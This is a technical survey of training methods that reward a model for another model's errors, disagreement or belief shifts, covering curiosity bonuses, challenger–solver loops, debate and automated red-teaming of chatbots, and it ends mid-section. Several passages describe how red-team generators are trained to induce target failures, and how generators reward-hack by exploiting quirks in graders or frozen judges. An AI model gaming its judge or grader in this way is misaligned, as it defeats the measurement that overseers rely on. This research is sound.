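# Rewarding a model for making another model err, disagree or be surprised

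## How one model's instability becomes another model's reward

Training usually rewards a model for doing a task well, but some methods reward it for its effect on another model. Some reward a game-playing agent for reaching situations that another network predicts badly. Others reward a language model for writing questions that draw offensive replies from a chatbot, questions that another model answers differently each time, or arguments that persuade a model acting as referee. These methods come from separate lines of work on exploration in games and robotics, safety testing of chatbots, automatic writing of training problems, and supervision of strong models by weaker ones.

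In these methods, the generator is the model in training, and the judge is another learned model that reacts to what the generator produces. The size of the judge's reaction becomes the generator's reward. An instability signal is any reward computed from how much the judge errs, disagrees, changes its answer or shifts its belief. A large reaction may mean that the generator has found a pattern the judge hasn't learned yet, but it may also come from a random outcome or a bug.

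### The training loop

The usual way to train a generator is reinforcement learning, for which Yuan (2022), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, gives the standard vocabulary. An agent observes the state of its environment, picks an action and receives a number, the reward. Its policy, written π, assigns a probability to each action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, which is the sum of future rewards with later ones discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

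G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

For a language model, the state is the text so far, the action is the next piece of text, and the main reward usually arrives once, at the end of the response. The procedure is the same wherever the reward comes from, whether that is a game's score or another neural network's output.

A generator that is a language model starts out fluent, and training against a judge can wreck the fluency, because gibberish that happens to upset the judge earns as much as a sensible question. Designers therefore charge the generator for drifting from the model it started as:

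maximise E[ R − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) ]

R is the reward, π_ref is the starting model, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. The weight β sets how strongly the policy is penalised for drifting from the starting model. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) gives the objective in this form and explains the penalty as a way to keep the text close to natural language. A textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), gives a different reason, which is that a policy that maximises only a learned reward may exploit the reward's errors. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the penalty keeps the policy near the region where the reward model had training data. As β approaches zero, the policy concentrates on the highest-scoring responses among those the starting model could produce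 at all. The KL penalty remains the most popular restraint of this kind in training from human feedback as of 2026, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

### Five signals

Prediction error is the simplest signal. The judge forecasts what the agent will see next, and the agent earns the size of the miss:

r = ‖ φ(s′) − φ̂(s′) ‖²

Here s′ is the next state, φ turns it into a list of features, and φ̂ is the judge's forecast of those features from the current state and action. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017), a companion network learns the features and keeps only what helps to predict the agent's own actions. The designer hopes that a large error marks a place where experience would teach the judge something. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) makes this hope precise by treating the bonus as a stand-in for the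 value of information, which is the rise in an optimal agent's expected return due to what it has observed so far. The bonus misleads the agent when the error is a poor measure of that value, as in the standard example of a television showing static.

With a single judge there is no way to see whether another would have made the same forecast. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, used five, each starting from different random weights and training on its own resample of the data. The agent earns the variance of their forecasts:

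r = (1/k) Σᵢ ‖ fᵢ(s, a) − f̄(s, a) ‖²

where fᵢ(s, a) is the forecast of model i for action a in state s, and f̄ is the average over all k models. The models should agree where data are plentiful and scatter where data are thin. Faced with pure chance they should all settle on the same average, so that the variance fades while the prediction error stays high. The formula also contains no outcome, only forecasts, and that allowed Pathak and colleagues to train the agent by differentiating the reward directly instead of by trial and error.

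A relative of ensemble variance drives methods in which one model, the challenger, writes questions for another, the solver. *R-Zero* (2025) is the best-known example here. Its challenger earns min(p, 1 − p), where p is the share of the solver's sampled answers that match the most common one. The reward peaks when half of them match, and the designers hope that such a question sits at the edge of what the solver can do. Selvendran and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Uncertainty*, object that one solver's uncertainty mixes real difficulty with that solver's learned biases, and they add a term for disagreement among three solvers. Suppose two solvers give the same answer in all ten samples and a third gives a different answer in all ten. Each solver alone is perfectly consistent and would earn the challenger nothing, but the disagreement term comes to 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1. (Two of their three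 solvers are the same network at different sampling temperatures, so a split like this one may only set one model family against another. The number does not reveal which is right.)

In automated red teaming, the search for prompts that make a model misbehave, the reward passes through two models. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, trained a generator to write questions x, sent each to a target chatbot, and had a classifier estimate the probability r(x, y) that the reply y was offensive. The generator's aim is to maximise the expected score,

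E[ r(x, y) ]

less a penalty for drift. The hope is to find failures before users do. Questions sampled from the generator before any training drew offensive replies 3.7% of the time. After reinforcement learning with the weakest penalty they tried, the figure passed 40%, but 78% of the questions now shared a single word. The generator had found one thing that worked and kept doing it. Put a flipped label in place of an offensive reply, and the same kind of reward covers adversarial examples, small edits to an input that change a classifier's answer.

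Debate makes the judge a referee. In the game that Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed, two agents answer a question and take turns making statements, and each maximises its probability of winning the judge's decision. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, have one language model play both the author of a mathematical solution and its critic. They put the case to a weaker model eight times and pay each side its share of the votes, v being the number that go to the author:

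r(author) = v/8  r(critic) = 1 − v/8

Six votes for the author earn the author 0.75 and the critic 0.25, before any penalties for format or length. This reward does not use the correct answer. The central claim of Irving and colleagues is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, the verdict should follow the truth, but they treat whether the claim holds in each setting as an empirical question.

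A shift of belief can also serve as the reward. Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDiscovery*, built a system that proposes hypotheses about a dataset, tests them with code, and scores each by how far the result moves a language model:

r = KL( P(θ | evidence) ‖ P(θ) )

θ is the probability that the data support the hypothesis. The system estimates both distributions by asking the model for repeated true-or-false answers, before and after it sees the result. Say the model answers "true" in two of ten samples before and nine of ten after. By the authors' counting rule its expected belief moves from 3/12, or 0.25, to 12/22, or about 0.55. It has crossed the halfway line, so the hypothesis counts as a surprise; a move from 0.25 to 0.45 would count for nothing. In this case the reward steers a tree search over hypotheses and changes no weights. The designers hope that what surprises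 the model would also be news to people, and in a study of more than 500 hypotheses two-thirds of the system's surprising finds did surprise domain experts. Some of the surprise, though, comes from a prior that never moves. *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (2026) updated the model's prior with the system's own earlier findings, and 37.5% of the surprises turned out to be spurious.

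### Three sources of a high reward

All five signals reduce the judge's reaction to one number, which doesn't identify the cause of the reaction. Statisticians have long distinguished reducible, or epistemic, uncertainty, which more data or training would remove, from irreducible, or aleatoric, uncertainty, which comes from randomness that no amount of learning can predict. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference with a coin flip and the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili may be equally unsure of both, but could look up the word in a dictionary. Whether uncertainty is reducible also depends on what the judge can observe. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two classes of points that overlap too much to tell apart on one measurement but separate cleanly once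 the learner has a second.

A fault in the judge fits poorly into the division between reducible and irreducible uncertainty. *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2021) splits the reducible part into the limits of the model class, chance variation in the training sample, and "procedural variability", the differences that come from random initialisation and the rest of the training procedure. Procedural variability is close to a quirk of one judge. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, points out that a bias built into the model class counts as irreducible to people who hold the class fixed but reducible to people willing to change it.

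*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that the usual definition of reducible uncertainty contradicts the usual measure of it. In Young's construction, every training example comes from one region, where the labels are fair coin flips, but the model must predict labels in another region, where a hidden bit determines them. No amount of data from the first region reduces the uncertainty about the second, but a single observation from the second removes it all. Whether uncertainty is reducible therefore depends on which data one can collect, which matters for a generator because it is often used to change where the data come from. Young also shows that ensemble disagreement can miss such uncertainty entirely. In a noisy version of the construction, the true uncertainty stayed at 0.368 nats (a unit of information), while the estimate from eight trained networks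 fell from 0.231 to 0.00035 during training.

When one model's instability is used to reward another, a high signal can have three causes. The first is real structure, a pattern in the task or the world that a better judge would also detect and could learn. The second is irreducible noise. The third is a quirk, an error peculiar to one judge or to judges built alike, that carries no information about the task.

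In this example with invented numbers, three inputs make a judge err for different reasons. Input A follows a rule that the judge has not learned. Input B is a fair coin flip, so the best forecast is one half and the squared error is always 0.25. Input C triggers a fault specific to this judge. A second judge does not have that fault, but it has not learned A's rule either.

| Input | Judge's error now | After training or a patch | Fall in error | Second judge's error now |
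|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: unlearned rule | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| B: fair coin | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| C: fault in one judge | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |

A generator rewarded for raw error will favor C, then A, then B. Rewarding learning progress, the fall in error after training, removes the reward for B, because the coin is as unpredictable after training as before, but C still earns the most. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) rewards an agent in this way and proves, under simplifying assumptions, that the reward is zero exactly when the judge has gained no information about its own parameters. Repairing a fault such as C changes those parameters, so it also counts as progress.

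The second judge gives the opposite result. It has no trouble with C, which shows that C is a quirk of the first judge, but it does no better than the first judge on the coin. Only A passes both tests, because the error on it falls with learning and a judge without the first one's fault still has trouble with it. This result depends a good deal on the choice of second judge. If the second judge was built and trained like the first, it may have the same fault, and C would then pass this test. A much stronger judge may already have learned A's rule, which would make A look like a quirk.

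Ensemble variance does not combine both tests, though it may look as if it does. It does fade on the coin, but it rewards disagreement among the judges, whereas the second-judge test checks whether they fail together. If one network in five has the fault behind C and the other four are right, the variance is 0.16 × 0.60, or about 0.10, so the generator still gets some reward for C. If all five make the same mistake on A, the variance there is zero.

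### What the judge is for

Whether C is a nuisance depends on why the judge is used. In curiosity methods, the judge is the learner. Pathak and colleagues update their forecasting models on the data the agent collects, and the reward is meant to bring in data worth learning from. A quirk in the judge wastes experience until training happens to remove it.

Red teaming tests the target model, so a quirk of the target counts as a finding. It hardly matters that another model would have answered politely, because users will be talking to this one. The classifier only scores the replies, so its quirks cause false alarms. Perez and colleagues warn that a flawed classifier may produce many of these, in which case other classifiers or people need to check its hits, and that it may also miss whole kinds of failure. The generator gets the same reward whether the fault is in the target or the classifier,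 although only a fault in the target is worth reporting.

Debate uses its judge only to score the debaters. Kenton and colleagues keep their judge frozen while the debaters train against it, so an argument that wins by exploiting a quirk in the judge keeps winning throughout training. This allows reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure.

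The solver in a challenger–solver loop is both the learner and the instrument. It trains on the challenger's questions, alternating with the challenger's own training, and a majority vote over its answers supplies the answer key. A mistake that the solver makes in every sample earns the challenger no reward and never shows up as uncertainty. If the solver makes the mistake in most samples but not all, the mistake wins the vote and can enter the next round of training as the correct answer. Selvendran and Zhang cite R-Zero's own figures for the accuracy of the answer key, which fell from 79% at first to 63% by the third round.

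## The view that surprise shows what can still be learned

Researchers who reward a model for surprising another model reason that a model already trained on plenty of some kind of data predicts it well, and that more of it changes the model little. Where the model predicts badly, or gives a different answer each time, it has probably trained on too little data. A large error therefore marks a place where more data would help, and rewarding the generator for the error directs it there without anyone having to list such places in advance. As the judge trains on what the generator finds, its error there falls and the reward falls with it, so training pushes the generator elsewhere.

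A large error doesn't always mean that the judge has seen too little data, since a coin flip or a fault in the judge can also produce one. People who hold this view know that, and several of their bonuses are designed to make the inference more reliable, either by changing what the judge has to predict or by comparing several judges. They also differ on how much surprise to reward. A curiosity bonus in a game grows with the size of the error, whereas most systems that write training questions give the highest reward for medium difficulty, on the ground that a question the solver has no hope of answering teaches it as little as an easy one.

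### Paying for prediction error

In 1991 Jürgen Schmidhuber described a pair of neural networks, one that chose actions and one that learned to predict what would come next. The first received the second's prediction error as a reward. Schmidhuber called the effect curiosity, and boredom was his name for what follows when the predictor has learned a place and the reward there dries up. (In another paper of the same year he proposed paying for the fall in the error instead, so that pure noise would earn nothing.)

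Raw images cause problems for this scheme. A network that predicts every pixel of a game screen makes large errors on details that don't affect play, and the agent receives a reward for each error. In their 2017 work on self-supervised prediction, Deepak Pathak and colleagues avoided this by predicting features of the screen, φ(s), instead of the screen s itself. They trained φ with an inverse model, a network that predicts which action the agent took between two successive screens from the features of both, so the training does not push φ to keep anything that doesn't help identify the action.

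In a game with a running figure and drifting clouds, pressing "jump" moves the figure, so φ has to encode the figure's position. The clouds drift whatever the agent does, so they don't help identify which button it pressed. φ can therefore omit them, and the agent then gets no reward for failing to predict them. An agent trained this way, with no points from the game, got through more than 30% of the first level of Super Mario Bros. The features don't protect against randomness that the agent itself causes, for example when it holds the remote control of a noisy television.

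Yuri Burda, Harrison Edwards, Amos Storkey and Oleg Klimov took a more drastic route in 2018 with random network distillation, which drops the forecast of the next screen altogether. Two networks look at the current screen. One has random weights that never change, so its output f(s) is an arbitrary but fixed function of the screen. The other trains to reproduce that output on the screens the agent visits, and its error is the bonus:

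r = ‖ f̂(s) − f(s) ‖²

On screens like those it has trained on, the second network f̂ comes close. On unfamiliar screens it misses.

Burda and colleagues explain this odd construction by listing four causes of prediction error. A predictor can miss because it has seen too little similar data, because the outcome is random, because it is too simple or lacks some necessary input, or because training failed to find a good fit. An exploring agent should be rewarded only for the first. The construction removes the second and third, because a fixed function of the current screen contains no randomness and a predictor at least as large as its target can in principle match it. However, the predictor now learns nothing about the game. Its error measures how unfamiliar a screen is, and unfamiliar screens are worth visiting only where novelty happens to lead to progress in the game.

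A bonus for reaching unfamiliar states helped in Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to find keys and doors through a long series of rooms and earns few points along the way. Reinforcement learning had made little progress on the game. Burda and colleagues' agent averaged 8,152 points with the bonus, while the same algorithm averaged 2,497 without it. The usual figure for an average human player is 4,753. In Venture, another game with sparse rewards, the bonus raised the score from zero to 1,859, but in Pitfall the agent found no points at all. These results support only the narrower claim that seeking the unfamiliar helps in games whose designers put rewards in unfamiliar places.

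### From committees to ensembles

Comparing several judges predates both of these bonuses. Sebastian Seung, Manfred Opper and Haim Sompolinsky published the idea in 1992 as query by committee. They asked how a learner should choose which examples to have labelled when each label takes money or effort to get. They kept a committee of models that all fitted the labels collected so far, and requested a label only where the members disagreed, so that every new label proved at least one member wrong.

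One of their two test problems was to find a hidden threshold between 0 and 1 from numbers labelled as above or below it. After a few labels, the threshold must lie in the interval between the highest number known to be below it and the lowest known to be above it. Suppose two committee members each place the threshold at random inside that interval. They disagree only about numbers between their two guesses, so every query falls inside the interval and shortens it. If the true threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in the interval, a query leaves 60% of its length on average, and ten queries leave about 0.6%. Ten numbers picked at random would leave about 17%, because as the interval shrinks, more of them fall outside it, where the label is already known. Seung and colleagues showed that the learner's error falls exponentially with the number of queries, and much more slowly with random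 examples.

The ensemble bonus that Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta introduced in 2019 applies the same principle to an agent that has to move through its environment to collect data. It uses five forecasting models as the committee and the variance of their forecasts in place of the vote. Selvendran and Zhang trace their own multi-solver reward to query by committee, but note that the older methods select examples from a fixed pool, while a reward trains the model that produces them.

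Disagreement within such a committee should fade with more data, even when the outcome is pure noise. For example, say five models each forecast a fair coin, with heads as 1 and tails as 0, after seeing their own ten flips. The forecast that minimises squared error is the share of heads seen so far, perhaps 0.4 for one model and 0.6 for another, and the expected variance among the five forecasts is 0.02. After a thousand flips each, all five forecasts are close to 0.5 and the expected variance is 0.0002. One model's expected squared error falls only from 0.275 to 0.250, because the coin's randomness alone contributes 0.25. An agent rewarded for variance would therefore stop flipping the coin, while one rewarded for error would continue.

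The argument requires models that output their averages. If the same five models could output only "heads" or "tails", each would pick the side that had come up more often in its own sample, and either side is equally likely to lead, however many flips the model has seen. After 999 flips each, the five models would still disagree 15 times out of 16. Seung and colleagues did not face this difficulty, because the labels in their test problems contained no noise. It returns with language models, because their sampled answers are much more like votes than averages. The argument also assumes that the models have learned enough. Early in training, they disagree about the coin as they do about anything else, so the bonus sends the agent to the coin as well as to things it can still learn.

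### Curiosity in reasoning training

Language models learn to reason partly by practising on problems with known answers, where a program checks the final answer and rewards a correct one. Models trained this way tend to settle early on a few ways of solving problems and stop trying others. In *CDE*, Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) aimed to prevent this with a curiosity bonus. They first tried counting how often each kind of solution had occurred, by converting every solution into a list of numbers and sorting the lists into cells. Most solutions fell into the same cell or neighbouring ones, so the counts were of little use for distinguishing them.

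They turned instead to the model's own probabilities. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that it writes, and their first bonus is the average negative logarithm of these:

B = −(1/T) Σₜ log π(oₜ | o₍<t₎, q)

Here q is the question, oₜ is the token at position t, and T is the length of the response. If every token had probability 0.9, B would be about 0.11. If every token had probability 0.5, it would be 0.69. The same model generates and scores the response, and it gets a higher reward for writing what it was unlikely to write.

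Left alone, such a bonus would pay best for gibberish, and Dai and colleagues name reward hacking as the danger. They therefore cap it at a fraction of the reward for correctness, r:

total = r + ω · min( |r|/κ, α·B )

The weight ω shrinks during training, α scales the bonus, and κ sets the cap. In an invented example, a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns −1, ω is 1, and κ is 2. A familiar solution gets a bonus of 0.1, and an unfamiliar one reaches the cap of 0.5. A right answer then earns 1.5 if it is unfamiliar and 1.1 if it is familiar, while a wrong answer earns −0.5 or −0.9. The cap is there so that no wrong answer, however unfamiliar, can score higher than a right one.

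Rewarding surprise thus favours right answers the model would seldom have produced, and among wrong answers it penalises confident ones more than hesitant ones. Dai and colleagues prove a version of both effects. The second has little to do with finding new material to learn, but it may account for some of the benefit. With the bonus, the model stayed more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, whereas in ordinary training this gap closed until confidence no longer indicated whether an answer was correct.

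Their second bonus is closer to the ensembles. Some reinforcement-learning algorithms train a critic, a network that estimates how much reward an unfinished response will receive. Dai and colleagues gave the critic up to sixteen output heads, trained each on a different subset of the data, and rewarded the model for the standard deviation among their estimates, again up to a cap. The heads' disagreement shrank steadily during training and was smaller on the training problems than on two sets of problems the critic had not trained on. One would expect both findings if the heads disagree more where training data is sparse.

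The gains were modest. On four mathematics benchmarks, with a model of 4 billion parameters, the confidence-based bonus raised the average score from 48.2 to 50.6, and the sixteen-headed critic raised a different baseline from 46.5 to 48.6. A critic with two heads made almost no difference. The schedule mattered as much as the bonus. With ω held constant throughout training, the average stayed at 48.2, and the best result came from a bonus that was strong early on and then dropped abruptly. In all of these experiments, answers were checked for correctness, and surprise only adjusted a reward that already depended on that check.

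### Questions that split the solver

Challenger–solver systems train without reference answers. They derive from asymmetric self-play in robotics, in which one agent sets tasks and earns a reward when another fails at them. A language model could earn that reward by writing unanswerable questions. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai, Pathak and colleagues, 2025) therefore rewards the question-writer only when the solver's sampled answers neither all match nor all differ. *R-Zero* uses a graded version of the same rule.

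The loop in *R-Zero* starts with two copies of one base model and no questions at all. With the solver frozen, the challenger writes mathematics questions and the solver answers each of them ten times. With p once more the share of answers that match the most common one, the challenger earns

r = 1 − 2 · | p − ½ |

which has the same shape as min(p, 1 − p) at twice the height. Five matching answers out of ten earn 1, eight earn 0.4 and ten earn nothing. A question loses some of its reward when near-copies of it fill much of the same batch. The challenger then writes 8,000 new questions, and the system keeps those on which between three and seven of the ten answers match. Finally the roles reverse. The challenger freezes while the solver trains on the questions that are left, earning 1 whenever it gives the majority answer, and the next round begins.

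Not every reward for learnable questions is highest at a middling success rate. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), a single model sets and solves programming tasks. It also aims for tasks that maximise "learnability", but it checks the answers by running code. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) gives *Absolute Zero*'s reward as one minus the solver's success rate, or zero if the solver never gets the task right. The three rules compare as follows.

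| Answers out of ten that match (or, for *Absolute Zero*, are correct) | *R-Zero* | Chen and colleagues | *Absolute Zero* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A designer who can check answers reliably can safely give the highest reward for a task the solver gets right once in ten tries. If the answers can't be checked reliably, ten different answers from the solver may just mean that the question is flawed.

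The authors of *R-Zero* offer a theoretical reason for the peak at one half. Earlier work had shown that the distance between the current solver S and the best one, S*, has a floor:

KL( S ‖ S* ) ≥ p(1 − p) / 2β²

β is the weight on the penalty for drift, and the right-hand side is largest when p is ½. So a question that the solver gets right half the time guarantees the most room for improvement. In that result, though, p is the rate at which the solver earns its training reward, and here the solver earns it for agreeing with its own majority. S* is then the solver that agrees with that majority most reliably, whether or not the majority is right. The bound shows that there is something left to learn without showing that it is mathematics.

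Noise also earns the reward, for the same reason that the committee of voters kept splitting over the coin. A solver that understands coins perfectly may still answer "heads" five times in ten when asked how a fair coin will land, so the question earns the full reward for ever. Few mathematics questions ask about a random outcome, but many are badly worded, and one with two equally natural readings splits the answers in the same way. According to the paper, its filter removes many ambiguous questions, since very low agreement often signals ambiguity. The filter catches questions whose answers scatter widely, but a question whose answers split evenly between two readings passes it and earns the full reward.

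Even so, the solver improves. The tests covered four base models and seven mathematics benchmarks, and included a control in which the solver trained on questions from a challenger that had never received the reward.

| Base model | Average before training | With an untrained challenger | With a trained challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 42.6 | 45.0 | 49.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.6 | 52.1 | 53.7 |
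| OctoThinker-3B | 26.6 | 27.5 | 29.3 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 36.4 | 37.0 | 38.5 |

The last two columns bear on this view. Rewarding the challenger for the solver's uncertainty added between 1.5 and 4.9 points compared with using questions from an unrewarded challenger. For Qwen3-8B, about two-thirds of the total gain came without this reward. Performance also improved outside mathematics, where the Qwen3-4B average rose from 26.3 to 31.2. Further training on human-labelled problems brought the same model to 2.35 points above a model trained only on the human labels. This would not be expected if the solver had merely become more consistent in its mistakes.

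Chen and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter model improved from 79.1% to 94.8% on three-digit multiplication and from 44.0% to 60.0% on linear equations. In an equally useful control, they rewarded only correct formatting, and the scores reached 82.6% and 55.3%. Formatting therefore explains little of the gain on multiplication but more than two-thirds of the gain on equations.

The loop in *R-Zero* decays at its answer key, whose accuracy fell from 79% to 63% over three rounds. *R-Zero* measured this on 200 questions per round, taking the answers of GPT-4o, a stronger model, as correct. A separate check with Gemini, Google's model, gave lower figures, from 71% down to 49%. The questions did get harder. The solver from the first round, held fixed, scored 59% on the first round's questions and 47% on the third's. At least part of that drop may come from ambiguous questions, because GPT-4o's answer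 to those is one choice among several and a solver that picks another is marked wrong.

Performance eventually falls as the labels become less accurate, but the two don't fall in step. The 4-billion-parameter model improved for three rounds and then lost 2.5 points in the fourth. A 0.6-billion-parameter model peaked after the first round, when about 71% of its labels were still correct, while the larger model kept improving with fewer than half of its labels correct. The authors conclude that wrong labels are not the main cause of the decline, and they suspect a general loss of variety in models that train on their own output. Results were worse when the question-writer and solver shared one set of weights. Label accuracy, as checked by Gemini, then started at 63% and fell to 33% by the third round, and the solver peaked after the first. The authors attribute this to overconfidence, since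 a question-writer that shares the solver's weights also shares its biases.

Later systems mostly keep the reward and add some guidance for the challenger. Yu and colleagues show the challenger up to five human-written examples before it writes a question, and mix human problems into the solver's training. They drew these from 5% of a set of 232,000, and an 8-billion-parameter model averaged 56.7 over nine benchmarks, against 53.7 for *R-Zero*. Wei, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Practice*, object that many different questions can expose the same weakness, so difficulty alone does not show what the solver should practise. They also observe that unguided challengers can pad their questions with more and more story text that adds no new constraint. In their system, a separate language model compares failed solutions with ones that match the majority answer, records what went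 wrong, and steers the challenger towards recurring mistakes. A solver of the same size averaged 57.4, against 53.8 for *R-Zero* in their tests. Some of that gain may come from the separate model, which already had training that the solver lacked.

*Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) makes a similar complaint about a loop for training models to use tools on images. It argues that a high reward shows how confused the solver is, but not whether the question calls for a tool or would make the solver better at using one. All three papers accept that a split vote can mark the limit of a solver's ability, but they dispute the assumption that all questions at that limit are equally worth practising.

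### Hypotheses that change a model's belief

AutoDiscovery applies this view to research, where the answers are not known in advance and must come from the data. Its reward depends on how much a test result changes a language model's true-or-false answers about a hypothesis. Agarwal and colleagues collected 30 answers from GPT-4o before the result and 30 after it.

To turn these answers into a belief, they treat each one as the flip of a coin with an unknown bias θ and describe what the model "believes" about θ by a Beta distribution, a standard curve for quantities between 0 and 1. The curve starts flat, as Beta(1, 1). If k of n answers are "true" before the evidence and m of n after it, the two beliefs are

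before: Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k)

after: Beta(1 + k + m, 1 + 2n − k − m)

The second line adds the new answers to the old ones instead of replacing them, which gives the prior some weight. When GPT-4o was asked to combine the two itself, in a check added in February 2026, it gave its prior almost no weight. A shift counts as a surprise only if the average belief crosses 0.5, or moves to or from exactly 0.5, no matter how much the two curves diverge.

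The threshold strongly affects what the system looks for. With n = 10, a model that answers "true" four times before the evidence and seven times after moves from an average of 0.42 to 0.55, a divergence of about 0.5 nats, and this counts as a surprise. A model that answers "true" zero times before and nine times after moves from 0.08 to 0.45. This does not count, although the divergence is 4.7 nats, more than nine times as large. Starting from zero, the model would have to answer "true" all ten times after the evidence. It is therefore easier to score a surprise on questions where the model was already undecided than on those where it was sure and wrong, although the model would seem to have more to learn from the second kind.

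The search itself drops the size of the shift altogether and pays 1 for a surprise and 0 for anything else. Hypotheses form a tree in which each new one grows out of the results on the branch above it. To decide where to grow next, the system gives every node H a score:

score(H) = (surprises at or below H) / N(H) + C · √( 2 ln N(parent) / N(H) )

N is the number of visits, and C sets the weight given to exploration. The first term favours branches that have produced surprises, and the second favours branches the search has seldom tried. The search also limits how many children a node can have until it has visited that node often enough, so that one promising node does not use up the whole budget.

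With 500 hypotheses for each of 21 datasets in biology, economics, finance and behavioural science, this search found 5 to 29% more surprises than the alternatives and came first on 17 datasets. When o4-mini, a model trained to reason at length, replaced GPT-4o, a simpler search that always followed the best branch did equally well. These results show that the search is good at finding surprises, but not that the surprises are worth having. Rewards for surprise usually fade as the model learns, but this judge is frozen, so a paraphrase of an old finding can count as a surprise again. The system merges such duplicates only after the search is over.

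The human evaluation is the better test. Agarwal and colleagues pooled 1,620 hypotheses from searches on four datasets, run with four different rewards, and had three people with master's degrees or doctorates in technical fields rate each one. Of the hypotheses found through belief shift, 67% surprised the raters (95% confidence interval 63 to 71%). The figure was 11% when the search instead rewarded hypotheses that the model labelled surprising when asked directly, 15% for those it labelled interesting, and 21% for those it labelled useful. The comparison strongly favours measuring a model's change of answer over asking for its judgement. The raters' familiarity with the subject made little difference, with figures of 62 to 66% in the three groups, all oddly below the overall 67%. The term "domain expert" overstates the raters' qualifications, since the study recruited them online by degree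 and some reported low familiarity with the dataset they were rating.

Raters found the hypotheses from all four rewards about equally interesting and useful. Those found through belief shift averaged 0.73 for interest and 0.79 for usefulness, and those found through the other three rewards scored within 0.03 of these averages. Selecting for the model's surprise therefore found hypotheses that people had not expected, but people valued them no more than the rest.

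Bugs could also produce surprises, so annotators reviewed 175 experiments on one dataset and judged about 98% of them both valid and faithfully carried out. Faulty code is therefore unlikely to explain most surprises, at least on that dataset. The review does not rule out chance, however. A system that tests 500 hypotheses on one dataset will find some correlations that would vanish in a second sample, and such a fluke surprises a statistician with a doctorate as much as it surprises GPT-4o.

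## The view that every failure an attacker induces is worth finding

A company about to release a language model has good reason to care about failures peculiar to that model, even though a result that surprises only one model is of little use to a scientist looking for discoveries. A quirk of the model under test is a defect, and someone who wants to misuse the system needs only one attack that works, however odd the weakness behind it. A designer should therefore reward the generator for any failure it induces, whether or not the same attack works on other models. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, trained a generator at OpenAI against nine frozen targets and found that attacks which beat one target did not always beat the others. They took this as a good sign, because it meant that the generator was probing each target for its own weaknesses.

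The argument applies only to the target, not to the grader, which is the model or program that decides whether a response counts as a failure. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) say that the risk of a generator exploiting the grader instead of the target is an open problem. Wallace and colleagues report that their generators commonly exploited ambiguous cases that the automatic check gets wrong.

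The attack must also be one that somebody could carry out. A generator allowed to rewrite the target's instructions could make the target fail every time, and we would learn nothing from those failures. Finally, rewarding every failure equally makes sense only if each new failure is worth about as much as the last, and most of the evidence against the view concerns this assumption.

### The objective, and why attacks repeat

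Perez and colleagues set the pattern in 2022 by training a generator to maximise the grader's expected score minus β times a KL penalty for drift. The method needs only the target's answers, not its weights, so the target can be a closed system. Most of the trained generator's questions shared one word, so much of its success probably came from variations on a single discovery.

Some of this repetition follows from the arithmetic. Take two kinds of attack, one that succeeds 60% of the time and one that succeeds 50% of the time. Compared with the starting model, the policy that maximises the objective multiplies the odds of the first kind against the second by

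exp( (0.6 − 0.5) / β )

When β is 1, the factor is 1.1 and the mix hardly changes. When β is 0.005, a value from one of the experiments below, the factor is about 485 million. The generator would then write almost only the first kind, even though the second would still expose a failure half the time. Real training runs stop well short of this optimum, but they move towards it.

A heavier penalty preserves variety but makes attacks less successful. At β = 0.1, the factor between the two kinds is only 2.7, while an attack that succeeds 60% of the time gains a factor of about 400 over one that never succeeds. Even with that gain, working attacks remain rare if the starting model writes one in a million tries. In *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, Zhang-Wei Hong and colleagues found that raising the penalty made attacks more varied but much less effective. They add that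 neither term of the objective rewards the generator for trying a new attack.

Many newer systems compare each attack with others on the same task. In the experiments of Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, the generator writes sixteen attacks per task, and each earns a reward r of 1 for success or 0 for failure. The update then gives attack i the weight

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ

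where r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the sixteen rewards. If four attacks succeed, each success gets a weight of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58, so the update makes the four successes more likely. If all sixteen succeed, every weight is zero. A generator that has found one reliable attack and written it sixteen times therefore gets no push towards a different one.

### Paying for variety

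Hong and colleagues added terms for randomness and novelty:

maximise E[ R(y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) − λ_E · log π(x|z) + Σᵢ λᵢ · Bᵢ(x) ]

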